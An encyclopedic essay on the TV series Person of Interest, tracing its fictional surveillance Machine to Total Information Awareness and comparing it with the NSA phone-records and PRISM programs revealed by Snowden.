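# Jonathan Nolan's Person of Interest, post-9/11 surveillance and the Snowden disclosures

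## The cameras and government programs behind the idea, before 2011

*Person of Interest* is an American crime drama that ran on CBS from 2011 to 2016. Its creator, Jonathan Nolan, had previously written films, many of them with his older brother, the director Christopher Nolan. Harold Finch (Michael Emerson), a reclusive billionaire and programmer, has built the US government a computer system, called the Machine, that watches everyone and predicts planned violence. It identifies people by their Social Security numbers. The government acts on the "relevant" numbers, which belong to people tied to terrorism, and ignores the "irrelevant" ones, which belong to people tied to ordinary violent crime. Finch hires John Reese (Jim Caviezel), a former CIA officer whom the authorities presume dead, to help him with the cases the government ignores. The Machine gives them only a number, so they have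 to find out whether its owner is the victim or the killer. According to Semafor's *Jonathan Nolan’s ‘Person of Interest’ predicted AI. Westworld is helping build it* (2025), the series was the fifth most watched show in America in the 2012–13 season.

### Cameras, Batman and a pitch

Nolan lived in Britain until he was about 11, during the Irish Republican Army's bombing campaign. In World Screen's *Exclusive Interview*, he recalled that the police and the security service MI5 responded by backing efforts to install security cameras everywhere. He saw the cameras as an extension of the panopticon, Jeremy Bentham's prison design in which guards can watch inmates at any time without the inmates knowing when. His family then moved to Chicago, which he told Collider did not have cameras on every corner. They began to appear there about twenty years later, and after the attacks of 11 September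 2001 he saw them everywhere.

Nolan said he understood as a small boy that there were more cameras than people to watch them. No one watched most of what they recorded, including acts of violence. The few people who did watch were looking for terrorism and could miss a kidnapping or a gang war. This focus on terrorism over other violence anticipates the series' split between relevant and irrelevant numbers. As cameras multiplied in American cities, there were again too few people to watch them, and Nolan concluded, as he explained in TIME's *The Real Government Data-Mining Program Behind the Machine on Person of Interest*, that only automation could process so much material. He gave all these accounts while promoting the series, so they served a promotional purpose, but they agree on the main points.

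Jonathan Nolan first used the idea in the Batman film *The Dark Knight* (2008). Batman spies mainly on his own allies in the comic books, but the Nolans had him turn a whole city's mobile phones into a surveillance system to find the Joker. His engineer, Lucius Fox, tells him that this is too much power for one person and destroys the system once it has served its purpose. While writing, Nolan had realised that only neural networks, programs that learn patterns from examples, could handle so much data, but there was no room for this in the film.

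Nolan said in Gizmodo's *Jonathan Nolan tells us why Person of Interest embraces the surveillance technology* that he wrote that material in 2005. Soon afterward, in December 2005, The New York Times revealed that the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications for the US government, had been monitoring, without court warrants, calls and emails between people in the United States and suspected terrorists abroad. President George W. Bush had signed the order authorizing the program on 4 October 2001, after the agency's director, Michael Hayden, proposed it.

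Eavesdropping of this kind starts from a suspect, but the NSA was also collecting data more widely. By the middle of 2002, according to Government Executive's *Two controversial counter-terror programs share parallels* (2006), the agency was secretly taking in huge amounts of phone and internet data and had found no technology that could pick out the meaningful parts in real time. Such bulk collection gathers records about whole populations, not only named suspects. The records are often metadata, which is data about a communication, such as who called whom and when, without its content. From call records alone, a computer can map someone's friends, colleagues and habits.

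The scandal gave *The Dark Knight* a political reading that Nolan had not intended. It also helps explain why the series treats surveillance differently. When Gizmodo asked why a technology too evil for Batman was acceptable for Finch, Nolan answered that surveillance had been "a question" in the film and was "a given" by 2011. Unlike Batman's side, which can destroy its system, Finch has handed his to the government and cannot take it back. He keeps only very limited access. In The Huffington Post's *'Person Of Interest' Creator Jonathan Nolan On Why We Should Be Paranoid* (2011), Nolan complained that people had read headlines saying the government could switch on a phone's microphone and had then gone back to not caring.

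Nolan mentioned the idea to J.J. Abrams, a creator of the series *Lost*, several hours into a meeting about film projects. Abrams recalled in NPR's *Abrams And Nolan Nab A 'Person Of Interest'* that he was drawn to the question of who is watching, and what would happen if the watcher could predict a crime. He also saw it as a superhero show without the costumes. Nolan had built it in much the same way, dividing Bruce Wayne, the man behind Batman's mask, into a rich recluse and a damaged vigilante. Nolan struggled to write Finch's voice until his wife, tired of hearing about the panopticon at home, told him to let Finch do the complaining.

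Nolan used Gmail as an example in his pitch. He told TIME that advertisements matched to the text of people's messages shocked them at first but soon stopped bothering them, because a machine, not a person, read the mail. In Smithsonian magazine's *How TV’s “Person of Interest” Helps Us Understand the Surveillance Society*, he called this a black box, a system that takes in data no human can see and gives out answers, and said it seemed the simplest way to stop officials from turning the Machine on their political rivals. The comparison makes the premise easy to accept, perhaps too easy, because a Gmail user can ignore an advertisement, whereas the Machine's answer sends an armed man after a stranger.

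### Total Information Awareness

Nolan told Smithsonian magazine that much of the Machine's mechanism came from Total Information Awareness (TIA), a Pentagon research program that ran from 2002 to 2003 and was meant to find terrorist plots by searching many databases at once. John Poindexter, a retired admiral and former national security adviser to President Reagan, led the program. He had been a central figure in the Iran-Contra affair, in which officials secretly sold missiles to Iran and passed the proceeds to rebels in Nicaragua. He was convicted in 1990, but an appeals court overturned the convictions a year later.

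By then, Poindexter had been interested in prediction for twenty years. CSO's *The Short Life, Public Execution and (Secret) Resurrection of Total Information Awareness* (2004) traced that interest to the attempt on Reagan's life in 1981 and the bombing of the US Marine barracks in Beirut. After the attempt on Reagan, Poindexter set up a White House group to plan ahead for crises. The Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), the Pentagon's research arm, took up similar work in the late 1990s under the name Project Genoa, with Poindexter as a contractor. Five weeks after 9/11, he pitched DARPA's director a plan he called "A Manhattan Project for Counter-Terrorism". In January 2002, he returned to government to run a new Information Awareness Office.

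Poindexter (2002) argued in *Overview of the Information Awareness Office* that terrorists must do ordinary things before an attack, such as travel, talk and buy equipment, and that these transactions leave a faint signature among everyone else's. Government Executive's *Terrorist-tracking tools* (2002) gave credit card purchases, pilot's licences and science degrees as examples of the data involved. *Protecting the Privacy of Individuals in Terrorist Tracking Applications*, by Golle, Thornton and colleagues (2005), listed a wider range of possible data sources, including phone calls, email, bank accounts, car rentals, housing, health data, hotel bookings and visas.

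How the search was to work is on record in DARPA's *Report to Congress regarding the Terrorism Information Awareness Program* (2003):

1. A "red team" of experienced analysts imagines attacks and works out what preparation each would need.
2. The team lists the transactions behind that preparation, such as air tickets for scouting a target, fees for special training or the materials for a bomb. Together they form a pattern.
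3. Intelligence analysts search the databases open to them for that pattern. DARPA stressed that they would look for predicted patterns, and not for whatever seemed unusual.
4. Software links the results to other people, places and events, and groups of analysts build competing explanations.
5. Other teams estimate which attacks might follow and put options before a decision-maker.

DARPA wanted warnings within an hour of a triggering event, and patterns that covered at least 90 percent of known past attacks by foreign terrorists.

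Genisys, one component of Total Information Awareness (TIA), was meant to let an analyst query scattered databases as if they were one, without moving the data. DARPA assured Congress that it was not building a central store. This answered part of the most famous attack on the program, a column in which William Safire of The New York Times warned of a grand database holding every purchase, prescription and website visit. But DARPA itself conceded that scattered records have a "practical obscurity", because nobody can easily put them together, and that TIA's tools could remove it.

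No one yet knew whether the method worked. To test it, DARPA was creating a simulated world of about 10 million people who phoned, travelled and shopped, so that researchers could hide simulated terrorists among billions of transactions. Nine military and intelligence organisations, including the NSA and the CIA, tried out other tools on foreign intelligence they already held. In May 2003, DARPA told Congress that it had no results to report on the hard part, which was finding a few traces in a mass of transactions without overwhelming analysts with false alarms.

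Poindexter expected privacy to be the main objection and wanted to address it with technology. In American RadioWorks' *John Poindexter*, he described a "privacy appliance" that would sit on top of a database and check each query before answering. DARPA was studying three related techniques. Anonymization would hide the identities of the people in the records until the law permitted someone to see them. Selective revelation would require an analyst to get further permission for each additional layer of data. An audit trail would record who had looked at what.

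Nolan told Gizmodo that Poindexter and others had all concluded that the best way to protect privacy under total surveillance was to track people by number, and that the Social Security number was the obvious one to use. The series took its numbers from this idea but reversed their purpose. TIA's codes were meant to hide a person's name from the analyst while showing the suspicious behaviour, whereas the Machine gives Finch a Social Security number that immediately identifies the person and withholds the behaviour.

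### The closure and what survived it

Safire's column appeared in late 2002, and the program never recovered from the criticism. DARPA renamed it Terrorism Information Awareness in May 2003 because the old name had suggested that it would compile dossiers on citizens. In July the press discovered that Poindexter's office was also studying a futures market in which experts would bet on coming attacks. Poindexter resigned in August.

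Congress cut off funding for Terrorism Information Awareness (TIA) in September 2003. "The lights are out," said Senator Ron Wyden, a leading opponent, in Government Executive's *Congress funds Defense, kills Terrorism Information Awareness* (2003). Section 8131 of the law, printed in the Congressional Record's *Conference Report on H.R. 2658, Department of Defense Appropriations Act, 2004* (2003), barred all spending on TIA or any successor, but it exempted "processing, analysis, and collaboration tools" for foreign intelligence on terrorism, as described in a classified annex. Agencies could deploy those tools only in lawful military operations abroad, or in foreign intelligence work conducted wholly overseas or wholly against people who were not US citizens.

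In National Journal's *TIA Lives On* (2006), the journalist Shane Harris reported, from documents and unnamed intelligence sources, that two of the most important components of TIA had moved to the Advanced Research and Development Activity, a research office at NSA headquarters in Fort Meade, Maryland. One was the prototype that tied all the tools together, which was covered by a $19 million contract and renamed "Basketball". The other, Genoa II, was a set of tools to help analysts and policy makers anticipate attacks, and was renamed "Topsail". The new sponsor also kept the experimental network going, but it dropped the work on privacy protection and audit trails, as Harris reported a few months later in Government Executive. Nolan had taken the numbers from those safeguards.

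It is uncertain whether any of this contributed to the warrantless wiretapping. Poindexter's deputy, Robert Popp, told Harris that the NSA had not used the tools for domestic eavesdropping as part of TIA, but that he could not speak for what the agency did outside the program. Two former officials said the agency had tried some of the tools, and one added that the software crashed under the load of the agency's data. By February 2006, Topsail was losing its funding too.

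### The makers' history and the record

Nolan and Greg Plageman, who ran the series with him, learned most of this from Harris. Harris's book *The Watchers* follows Poindexter and the surveillance programs that grew up around his ideas. Nolan told TIME that he had worked out the Machine from the book and from talks with unnamed former NSA, CIA and technology workers. Harris also visited the show to brief its makers. They learned the history from Beirut to TIA from him, and he made them think about how long a government can store what it has gathered. Nolan said the series had at first overlooked how cheap storage was becoming.

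Nolan and Plageman got some details of this history wrong. Nolan told NPR in November 2011 that Poindexter was "heading DARPA in 2003 and 2004", and that when Congress closed the program there, Poindexter moved it into the NSA. Poindexter ran only one office of DARPA, and he had left the government before Congress acted. The transfer came later, with a new sponsor and under an exemption that Congress had written. Nolan added that nobody really knew what had become of the program, but Harris had published a good part of the answer five years earlier. Plageman told World Screen that Congress shut TIA down in 2005, though it did so in 2003. He also said that the surveillance projects then went into the "Black Budget", the secret part of intelligence spending, which was true of the two components that Harris traced.

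These slips don't affect the substance. Nolan's remark that the government had been trying to build such a system for at least 15 years is accurate almost to the year, since DARPA dated its own work on the problem to 1996. He overstated the similarity when he told NPR that TIA was "basically exactly" what the series imagined. TIA was a set of experimental tools for human analysts, who would choose the patterns, run the searches and argue over the results, while the Machine does all of that alone and is almost never wrong. Nolan told The Huffington Post that the only science fiction in the show was that the government had built something that worked.

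## The Machine and the privacy argument in the first two seasons, 2011 to May 2013

### From data to a number

In the story, Finch spends about seven years on the Machine and hands it to the government in 2009, when only seven or eight people know it exists. The Machine takes in phone calls, credit card records, internet searches and surveillance camera footage. The cameras get most of the screen time because they look exciting, but Nolan told NPR they were "the least sophisticated part" of the system.

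The Machine then has to find intent in all this material. In a speech that NPR played, Finch explains that it looks for plotters and schemers, whatever they are plotting. The closest real technology Nolan cited was the software credit card companies use to learn a customer's habits, so they can phone about unusual purchases. He called it "sort of exactly the same technology", but this overstates the similarity, because an odd purchase doesn't reveal a motive and the card company can ask the customer about it. Nolan later told Smithsonian magazine that deducing a person's motives would take a machine at least as smart as a person, and that this part of the show was still science fiction.

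The Machine then sorts its results into relevant and irrelevant. Finch says a machine does not understand which crimes matter to national security, so people have to draw that line for it. The line has little to do with how serious the harm is. In "Baby Blue", a six-month-old girl's number is irrelevant, although her father's wife has ordered her murder. In "Root Cause", an irrelevant number leads Finch and Reese to a plot to assassinate a congressman. The Machine erases the irrelevant results every night.

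Relevant names reach the government in disguise, appearing in the reports of intelligence analysts who never wrote those names, as Keegan and Boys pointed out in *Person of Interest 1.22 Review*. Finch receives the irrelevant numbers by answering a payphone, through a back door, or hidden way into the system. He learns whose number it is, but not what the crime is, when it will happen or what part the person will play in it.

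The New Republic's *The TV Shows That Prepared Us for the NSA Scandal* took this to mean that the Machine cannot tell victims from perpetrators, so everyone on camera starts out equally incriminated. But in the story, Finch deliberately designed the Machine to withhold that information because he wanted to limit what anyone could do with the output. Nolan also had a simpler motive. He told Smithsonian magazine that the bare number was a great starting point for drama, and that the writers were "not shy about that".

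### The first case

The first number in the series belongs to Diane Hansen, an assistant district attorney in New York who is prosecuting a drug killing. Her job gives her obvious enemies, so Reese first watches her as a likely victim. He then discovers that she runs a ring of corrupt police officers, who are about to murder another prosecutor, Wheeler, and frame a former convict for it. Reese saves Wheeler and his young son, kills the detective who leads the officers, and exposes Hansen in open court. He also blackmails one of the ring, Detective Lionel Fusco, into becoming his informant in the police department.

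The number was correct, but it belonged to the killer rather than to anyone in danger, and Reese learned this only by watching her further. Gizmodo's *Person of Interest pilot delivers gray-area ethics and surveillance science fiction* compared the operation to a "subversive version" of Precrime, the police department in the film *Minority Report* (2002) that arrests people for murders they have not yet committed. Finch and Reese treat a prediction as a reason to investigate, whereas Precrime treats it as proof of guilt. *The Discourse of Fear in American TV Fiction* (Fernández Morales and Menéndez Menéndez, 2016) counted 16 victims and 7 aggressors among the first season's cases, so assuming that every number belonged to a criminal would have been wrong more than two-thirds of the time.

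### The argument for the black box

Nolan argued for the black box on the assumption that total surveillance already exists and will not go away. Anyone who can look inside such a system can use it for purposes other than fighting terrorism. His examples were eliminating political rivals and sorting Americans by their political leanings.

Trust in the present government does not solve this, because the records will outlast that government. Nolan asked in Smithsonian magazine what might happen if, three presidents later and in a different political climate, the White House still had access to his emails from 2013. Hollywood had a precedent in the House Un-American Activities Committee, which hunted for communists there after the Second World War and made people testify about what Nolan, in his interview with Gizmodo, called their "social networks". His solution was to let the Machine read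 everything but show humans only its answer.

Officials cannot query the Machine, which protects people against several kinds of abuse. An official cannot use it to read a former wife's messages, look for material to blackmail a senator, or find out who attended a protest. TIA's safeguards would have been weaker in this respect, since its analysts would still have run the searches. The danger also appears in the story, when an NSA official tries to seize control of the Machine in flashbacks in the episode "Super".

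But sealing the data does not control what the Machine is used for. If a government widened its definition of terrorism to include protesters, the Machine would deliver their numbers and still be working as designed. The first season has a similar case. Alicia Corwin, the government's contact with the project, tells Finch's business partner, Nathan Ingram, that the Machine will flag anyone who discovers its existence. In "Wolf and Cub", Reese has Fusco look into Finch's past, and the Machine classes both men as potential threats, though neither is planning an attack.

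A sealed system also hides its mistakes. The official who receives a name cannot check the evidence behind it, and the person named never hears about it and so cannot appeal. The series raised the possibility of error in its second episode, "Ghosts", in which the number belongs to a teenager who supposedly died two years earlier. In the episode summary in Netflix's *Person of Interest*, Reese and Finch question "the infallibility of the Machine". The Machine turns out to be right, because the girl is alive and still has a price on her head.

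The mistakes that follow are mostly human. Finch and Reese assume a doctor is a rapist's next victim when she is planning to kill him, and they mistake a building superintendent for a stalker when he is protecting a tenant from one. They discover both errors in time because they keep investigating. The government is less careful. In the second-season finale, "God Mode" (May 2013), Reese works out that Daniel Aquino, a nuclear engineer whom the government agent Sameen Shaw had killed on orders, must have been connected to the place where the government keeps the Machine. Nobody outside the secret program could have challenged the order to kill him. When Shaw uncovers a corrupt plot and her employers turn on her, the Machine classes her number as irrelevant.

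### How the heroes break the seal

In a flashback to 2009, Finch assures Ingram that nobody can abuse, alter or access the Machine. Ingram wants an off switch or a back door in case the government misuses it. Finch refuses, because any way in for the two of them would also let in someone else. After Finch leaves, Ingram restarts the system and creates a file called "Contingency".

Both men have a point. Without a back door, no one could help the people the government ignores. But in the first season's finale, a hacker called Root hires killers to attack her so that her own number will come up and lead her to Finch, whom she kidnaps. By the end of the second season, she can communicate directly with the Machine.

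Finch and Reese also invade people's privacy every week by more ordinary means. The Machine gives them so little information that they have to discover the rest by following people, bugging their rooms and taking over their phones. Most of the people they spy on are victims. When NPR's John Donvan asked whether the two heroes were violating everybody else's privacy, Nolan answered "Yup. Yup." He called it one of the paradoxes of the show and said he was "pretty torn" about surveillance himself.

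That is a larger concession than he made it sound, because it undoes his comparison with Gmail. In the series, two men do listen to private conversations, without a warrant or supervision. Viewers forgive the men because they know them and can see that they mean well, but the people under surveillance have no such assurance.

Nolan's other main claim about privacy was that its loss can go unnoticed. He told Smithsonian magazine that people would know if someone took away their right to speak or assemble, but might learn that they had lost their privacy only when it was "far too late" to act. He also mentioned the old practice of sealing letters with wax. The seal is easy to break, but the recipient can see when it has been broken, whereas an email doesn't show whether someone else has read it.

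He overstated the contrast a little when he said that people would notice the loss of any right in the Bill of Rights, because that includes the Fourth Amendment's protection against unreasonable searches. But his basic point, that people can lose their privacy without noticing, is sound, and it also applies to his own black box. The public can be unaware that the data exists even if officials can't see it. In "Ghosts", Finch worries that the Machine would have to be shut down if the public ever found out. If people can't see the loss for themselves, they have to learn about it from someone on the inside.

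### "No Good Deed"

The episode "No Good Deed" aired on 10 May 2012, about thirteen months before the first Snowden disclosures. Its subject, Henry Peck, passes for a financial analyst but works at an NSA listening station in New York. He is careful enough to have written a 78-page brief against a speeding ticket. When a superior congratulates him on a report that identified an official involved in a major terrorist attack, Peck knows that he never included the official's name.

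Nice Girls TV's *PERSON OF INTEREST Recap* traces Peck's reasoning. He has six reports that he did not write, containing names that each helped stop a major attack. An internal audit found that someone was taking as much information out of the NSA as the agency was putting in. Peck reasons that only massive illegal surveillance could produce such accurate names, and that no group of people could read that much data. He concludes that someone has built a machine to do it.

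Peck starts by asking his superiors. Someone plants drugs in his apartment, the police arrest him, his employer suspends his security clearance, and a government assassin comes to his home. Peck then throws a bottle at a police car to get arrested again, and tells the whole story to Fusco, who thinks he is crazy. Peck steals a phone and calls the Office of Special Counsel, the federal office that takes complaints from whistleblowers. The people hunting him trace the call, and a sniper fires on the taxi as Reese drives him away.

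Finally, Peck arranges to meet a reporter, but Finch comes instead. He confirms that the Machine exists, admits that he built it, and gives Peck a new identity, plane tickets and access to a well-funded bank account. He also tells Peck to stop asking questions, and the public does not learn that Peck was right.

The episode is hard on the government, whose officials try to murder an honest employee for noticing that they are breaking the law. Its treatment of Finch is more uncomfortable, because he saves Peck's life but also keeps the secret that the assassins were sent to protect. Doux Reviews' *Person of Interest* (2012) found it surprising that Finch has no doubts about having built the Machine, only about the people he gave it to, who are "more ruthless than I anticipated". It also wondered how a genius had failed to see this coming. The question is fair, since Finch had designed the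 whole system on the assumption that officials would misuse the data, yet he trusted them with the results.

### The charge that the series excuses surveillance

Fernández Morales and Menéndez Menéndez make the fullest version of this charge, reading the first four seasons through the work of the sociologist Frank Furedi. Furedi argues that after 9/11 Western societies stopped asking how probable a danger was and began to act on any danger that was possible. In his account, people come to see disaster as only a matter of time and themselves as too weak to prevent it, and then accept almost any measure offered as protection.

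The series fits this pattern. Every number identifies someone who will soon be involved in violence, and because that person may be a victim or a killer, anyone might be an enemy. Most of the victims are frightened and grateful, and nearly all the power to act belongs to Finch's small team, which breaks the law whenever it needs to. Fernández Morales and Menéndez Menéndez acknowledged that the show portrays corrupt police, illegal detention and torture, but called these "timid hints" of criticism. The heroes despise the government's methods but never consider political action against them. The organised privacy movement that appears in the third season turns out to have been created by a villainous company.

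"No Good Deed" supports their case better than its plot first suggests. They quote Reese's conclusion about Peck's discovery: "There's no one to tell." Their claim that the series helps shape public attitudes is weaker, because they analysed scripts and did not study viewers. Peck's story could as easily leave a viewer angry as resigned.

A more damaging objection concerns the Machine's accuracy. Grondin and Hogue (2023), in *Person of Interest as Media Technology of Surveillance*, argued that the series adds to the hype about big data as a cure-all "while banalizing surveillance". They thought it could have examined the politics of surveillance by algorithm, but failed to because it uncritically accepted the ability of artificial intelligence to detect threats. This objection applies however wicked the officials are. If the Machine is almost never wrong, each episode sets a violation of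 privacy against a life that only the violation could save, and saving the life will usually seem more important.

Nine years earlier, David Grondin had viewed the show more favourably. His *Publicizing the US National Security State through Entertainment* (2014) treated its dark future as a possible basis for criticising a state that violates its citizens' privacy. MediaCommons' *Terror TV and Person of Interest* likewise found the show's earlier picture of inescapable surveillance far from cheerful, and objected mainly to the final season because it made automated security look benevolent. It argued that the tears of women agents in recent counter-terrorism dramas do not show true remorse: "We don't feel bad about these actions; we feel bad around them." The remark also fits Finch, who grieves over what he has lost because of the Machine but keeps answering its calls to the payphone.

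Some likely critics of the series admired it. In the Electronic Frontier Foundation's *Person Of Interest's Creators Explain Why A.I. Could Be The New A-Bomb*, a researcher at the digital rights group called the series "the best possible kind of homework", though he was glad to see the end of the "silly" story about privacy terrorists. *Man vs. Machine vs. Machine*, in the libertarian magazine Reason, said the series contained "countless examples" of the folly of letting government sacrifice liberty for security.

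In his October 2013 interview with Smithsonian magazine, Nolan said he had occasionally read that the show was an "apologia for PRISM", the NSA program that obtains users' communications from US internet companies. He called the idea ridiculous, as he did the earlier claim that *The Dark Knight* had defended George W. Bush. He described the series as a mechanism for "posing questions, not supplying answers".

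This is a convincing reply to the accusation of propaganda. The first two seasons aired before the public had heard of PRISM, and in them officials kill people to hide a broadly similar program. The reply is less convincing against Grondin and Hogue, who object to what the series takes for granted. In the same interview, Nolan said that the show assumed the surveillance state was here to stay, and that a device like the Machine could be a good thing "in the right hands". Those are answers, and the plot favours them by giving Finch a back door and making the Machine's numbers right.

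## The Snowden disclosures and Nolan's claim to have been right, from June 2013

On 5 June 2013, less than a month after the second season ended, The Guardian published a secret court order requiring a subsidiary of the phone company Verizon to give the NSA, every day for three months, the records of all its customers' calls, including local ones. The order covered only metadata, such as the length of each call. Senator Dianne Feinstein, chair of the Senate intelligence committee, said the next day that the court had been renewing the order for seven years.

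That same day, The Guardian and The Washington Post revealed PRISM. An internal NSA presentation named nine internet companies, including Microsoft, Google, Facebook and Apple, as sources of emails, chats, photos and files. According to one slide, the NSA collected data directly from the companies' servers, which the companies denied. Edward Snowden, an NSA contractor, identified himself as the source on 9 June. At the end of July, The Guardian described XKeyscore, a tool for searching the internet traffic the agency had stored. Analysts could search emails, chats and browsing histories by typing a justification into a form, without a judge's approval.

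### The makers' reaction

Plageman told TIME in June that they were already printing "Toldja!" T-shirts for Comic-Con, the San Diego fan convention, but there were no such shirts. Nolan said that nobody who had read Shane Harris's *The Watchers* would be surprised by PRISM. He added that, "having been granted the power of prophecy," he was going to root for jet packs.

When BuddyTV spoke to them that summer, Nolan said he was surprised by "the lack of outrage". He said a Pew poll suggested that more than half of Americans were not much bothered by PRISM. The writers had always imagined a massive public outcry if anyone discovered the Machine, and he now thought that outcry might be "the only science fiction aspect of the show". In 2011 he had said that the only science fiction was a government system that worked.

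In October, Nolan told Smithsonian magazine that he had reacted with "a mixture of jubilation and horror", and said, "We were right, oh, dear, we were right." He also said that the disclosures "weren't revelations at all" to people who read the newspapers carefully, because the NSA whistleblower William Binney had been saying the same things publicly for years. Plageman blamed the muted response on convenience. He had tried software for browsing more privately and found that it slowed things down.

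In January 2014, Nolan told a Television Critics Association panel that the disclosures had "validated our decision to wear tinfoil hats". The Associated Press (2014) reported that he also admitted to gloating briefly, since some observers had called the show far-fetched when it began. He was more modest in May 2025, when he told Semafor that he "wouldn't credit us with any particular gift for prophecy", because the pieces had been there for anyone who looked. By then, interviewers were asking him mainly about artificial intelligence.

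### What was already known

Nolan was right that the government was collecting data about people it did not suspect of anything, as the Verizon order proves. PRISM, the program he usually mentioned, is weaker evidence, because the NSA used it to collect the communications of foreigners it had chosen as targets, including messages Americans sent them. The phone-records program was much closer to the premise of the series.

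His remark about careful newspaper readers also holds up fairly well for phone records. USA Today had reported in May 2006 that the NSA was gathering the call records of tens of millions of Americans. Pew Research Center's *Public Says Investigate Terrorism, Even If It Intrudes on Privacy* (2013), the poll Nolan cited, reports that 33 percent of Americans said they were following that story very closely in 2006, compared with 27 percent for the Verizon story in 2013.

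But newspaper readers would also have come across official denials. In March 2013, Senator Ron Wyden asked the director of national intelligence, James Clapper, whether the NSA collected any type of data on millions of Americans. Clapper answered "No, sir", and then "not wittingly". A month earlier, the Supreme Court had dismissed a challenge to the law behind PRISM because the people suing could not show that the government was likely to intercept their communications.

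Snowden's documents supplied the proof that Binney could not. The American Civil Liberties Union was a customer of the Verizon subsidiary named in the leaked order, so it could sue, and in May 2015 a federal appeals court ruled that the phone-records program went beyond what Congress had authorized. Nolan's comment that the disclosures "weren't revelations" undervalues this proof, which a court needed even though Binney's word was enough for a television writer.

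### The missing outcry

Pew and The Washington Post interviewed 1,004 adults on 6–9 June, before most people had heard Snowden's name. The interviewers said the NSA had reportedly been "getting secret court orders to track telephone call records" of millions of people as part of its terrorism investigations. They asked whether this was "an acceptable or unacceptable way for the federal government to investigate terrorism". Of those interviewed, 56 percent said it was acceptable and 41 percent said it was unacceptable.

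Nolan's "more than half" referred to phone records, not PRISM. Asked separately whether the government should be allowed to "monitor everyone's email and other online activities" if officials said this might prevent attacks, 52 percent of respondents said no and 45 percent said yes. That question did not describe PRISM either, since PRISM had foreign targets. The only published question that described PRISM was only about how closely people were following the news, and 26 percent said very closely.

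In January 2006, under President Bush, 75 percent of Republicans and 37 percent of Democrats accepted the NSA's warrantless eavesdropping on suspects. In the June 2013 poll, under President Obama, 52 percent of Republicans and 64 percent of Democrats accepted the tracking of phone records. The programs and the questions differed, but many people seem to have been judging the president as much as the surveillance.

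Public opinion later turned slowly against the NSA. Pew Research Center (2013) ran a second poll on 12–16 June, with a simpler question about the government's collection of phone and internet data to fight terrorism, and 48 percent approved while 47 percent disapproved. The new wording probably explains much of the drop from 56 percent. When Pew repeated the simpler question in January 2014, 40 percent approved and 53 percent disapproved.

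Nolan was therefore right to admit that there had been no great outcry, but he gave up on the public rather early. He also told Smithsonian magazine in October 2013 that both parties were "in lockstep" behind the president. But three months earlier, an amendment to stop the bulk collection of phone records had failed in the House of Representatives by only 217 votes to 205, with many members of both parties on each side.

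### The Machine and the NSA's programs

| | The Machine | Phone-records program | PRISM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scope | Everyone | A large share of calls made in the US, with no suspicion needed | Foreigners abroad whom analysts choose, and anyone in contact with them |
| Data | Content and metadata, including camera footage | Metadata only | Content and metadata |
| Who could look | Nobody; the Machine gives out only Social Security numbers | Trained NSA analysts, starting from a number that a designated official had approved | Analysts at the NSA and, for part of the material, the CIA and FBI |
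| Automation | Complete | Software linked the numbers; people chose the starting point and read the results | Software sorted the material; people chose the targets and read the results |
| Storage | Irrelevant results erased every night | Five years | Usually five years |
| Prediction | Identifies people before planned violence | None | None |

The phone-records program worked by "contact chaining". An analyst began with a number linked to terrorism, then looked at every number in contact with it, every number in contact with those, and, until early 2014, one step further. The NSA used fewer than 300 starting numbers in 2012, but if each phone had 75 new contacts, the third step from just one of them would reach about 420,000 numbers (75 × 75 × 75).

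This method finds the associates of a known suspect. The Machine identifies suspects by analysing everything everyone does, which neither program in the table attempted. The NSA's SKYNET program came closer, because it scored phone users by their behaviour.

The greatest difference between the show and the NSA's programs is that Nolan's black box keeps people from seeing the data, while the NSA's tools gave analysts access to it. In September 2013, the agency's inspector general reported 12 confirmed cases of deliberate misuse in the previous ten years to the Senate. Several involved employees who had looked up partners or former partners. The number is small for so large an agency, but it includes only people who were caught or confessed. Finch designed the Machine to prevent this kind of abuse. Nolan had correctly predicted the data collection, but the real government had not adopted his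 safeguard.

### What the programs achieved

The Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board, an independent federal agency that reviews counter-terrorism programs, examined both programs in 2014 with access to classified material.

Its January report found no case involving a threat to the United States in which the phone-records program had made a concrete difference to the outcome of a counter-terrorism investigation. In seven years, the program had arguably helped to identify one unknown terrorism suspect, a San Diego taxi driver who had sent money to the Somali group al-Shabaab. He was not planning an attack, and the board thought the FBI might well have found him anyway. More often, the records duplicated information investigators already had. The board concluded, by three votes to two, that the program had no sound basis in law and should end.

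In July, the board was much more favourable to Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act, the law behind PRISM. It found that this surveillance had helped the government discover previously unknown terrorists and disrupt specific plots. In about thirty of the cases it reviewed, information from Section 702 had provided the first lead. The board considered the core of the program lawful, but worried about how many of Americans' communications the program might be collecting and about agencies' searches for them.

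The program that resembled the Machine in its reach had produced almost nothing, while the one that started from chosen targets had produced results. This counts against the idea that gathering everything saves lives. But it is not a fair test of the Machine, because the NSA had only call records and wasn't trying to deduce motives from them.

### Vigilance

When the third season began in September 2013, the writers had a real leak to respond to. Plageman had told TIME that it would be interesting if there were "any organized resistance". Nolan told Smithsonian magazine that the show was exploring a backlash, but wondered whether this was wishful thinking given the "slightly underwhelming response" to Snowden.

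The backlash comes from Vigilance, an armed anti-surveillance group led by Peter Collier (Leslie Odom Jr.). Collier is angry because the government wrongly detained his brother as a terrorism suspect, and his brother killed himself in custody. Vigilance steals documents about the Machine project, code-named Northern Lights, and releases them to the press. Officials respond by shutting the project down, so exposure briefly seems to work.

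In the finale, "Deus Ex Machina" (May 2014), Vigilance kidnaps the people behind Northern Lights and puts them on trial in what it believes is a worldwide broadcast. Collier shoots a presidential assistant dead. When the official who runs the program refuses to name the Machine's creator, Collier is about to execute her, but Finch stands up and confesses to building it.

Nobody outside hears the confession because John Greer, who works for a company called Decima, has diverted the broadcast to an office across town. Greer tells Collier that he was the anonymous voice who recruited him, and that he created Vigilance to help sell Decima's own surveillance system, Samaritan. A bomb then destroys the building. A senator sees the explosion, takes it for terrorism, and authorizes Greer to switch on Samaritan, which is stronger than the Machine and has no one like Finch overseeing it.

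The ending has precedents, since TIA and the warrantless wiretapping both followed an attack. As a response to Snowden, it is much bleaker than real events, in which his leak had put the NSA on the defensive. It also fits poorly with the hope Plageman expressed to BuddyTV of "showing people ways that it could matter" when they lose their privacy. The story of Collier's brother does show this, but the characters who organise against surveillance are killers.

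### The law since then

In June 2015, Congress passed the USA Freedom Act, which ended the NSA's bulk collection of phone records that November. Under the new program, the phone companies kept the records, and the NSA needed a court's approval to obtain those connected with a particular number. The NSA deleted hundreds of millions of records in 2018 after receiving some it had no right to hold. It stopped using the program the next year and lost the legal authority for it in March 2020.

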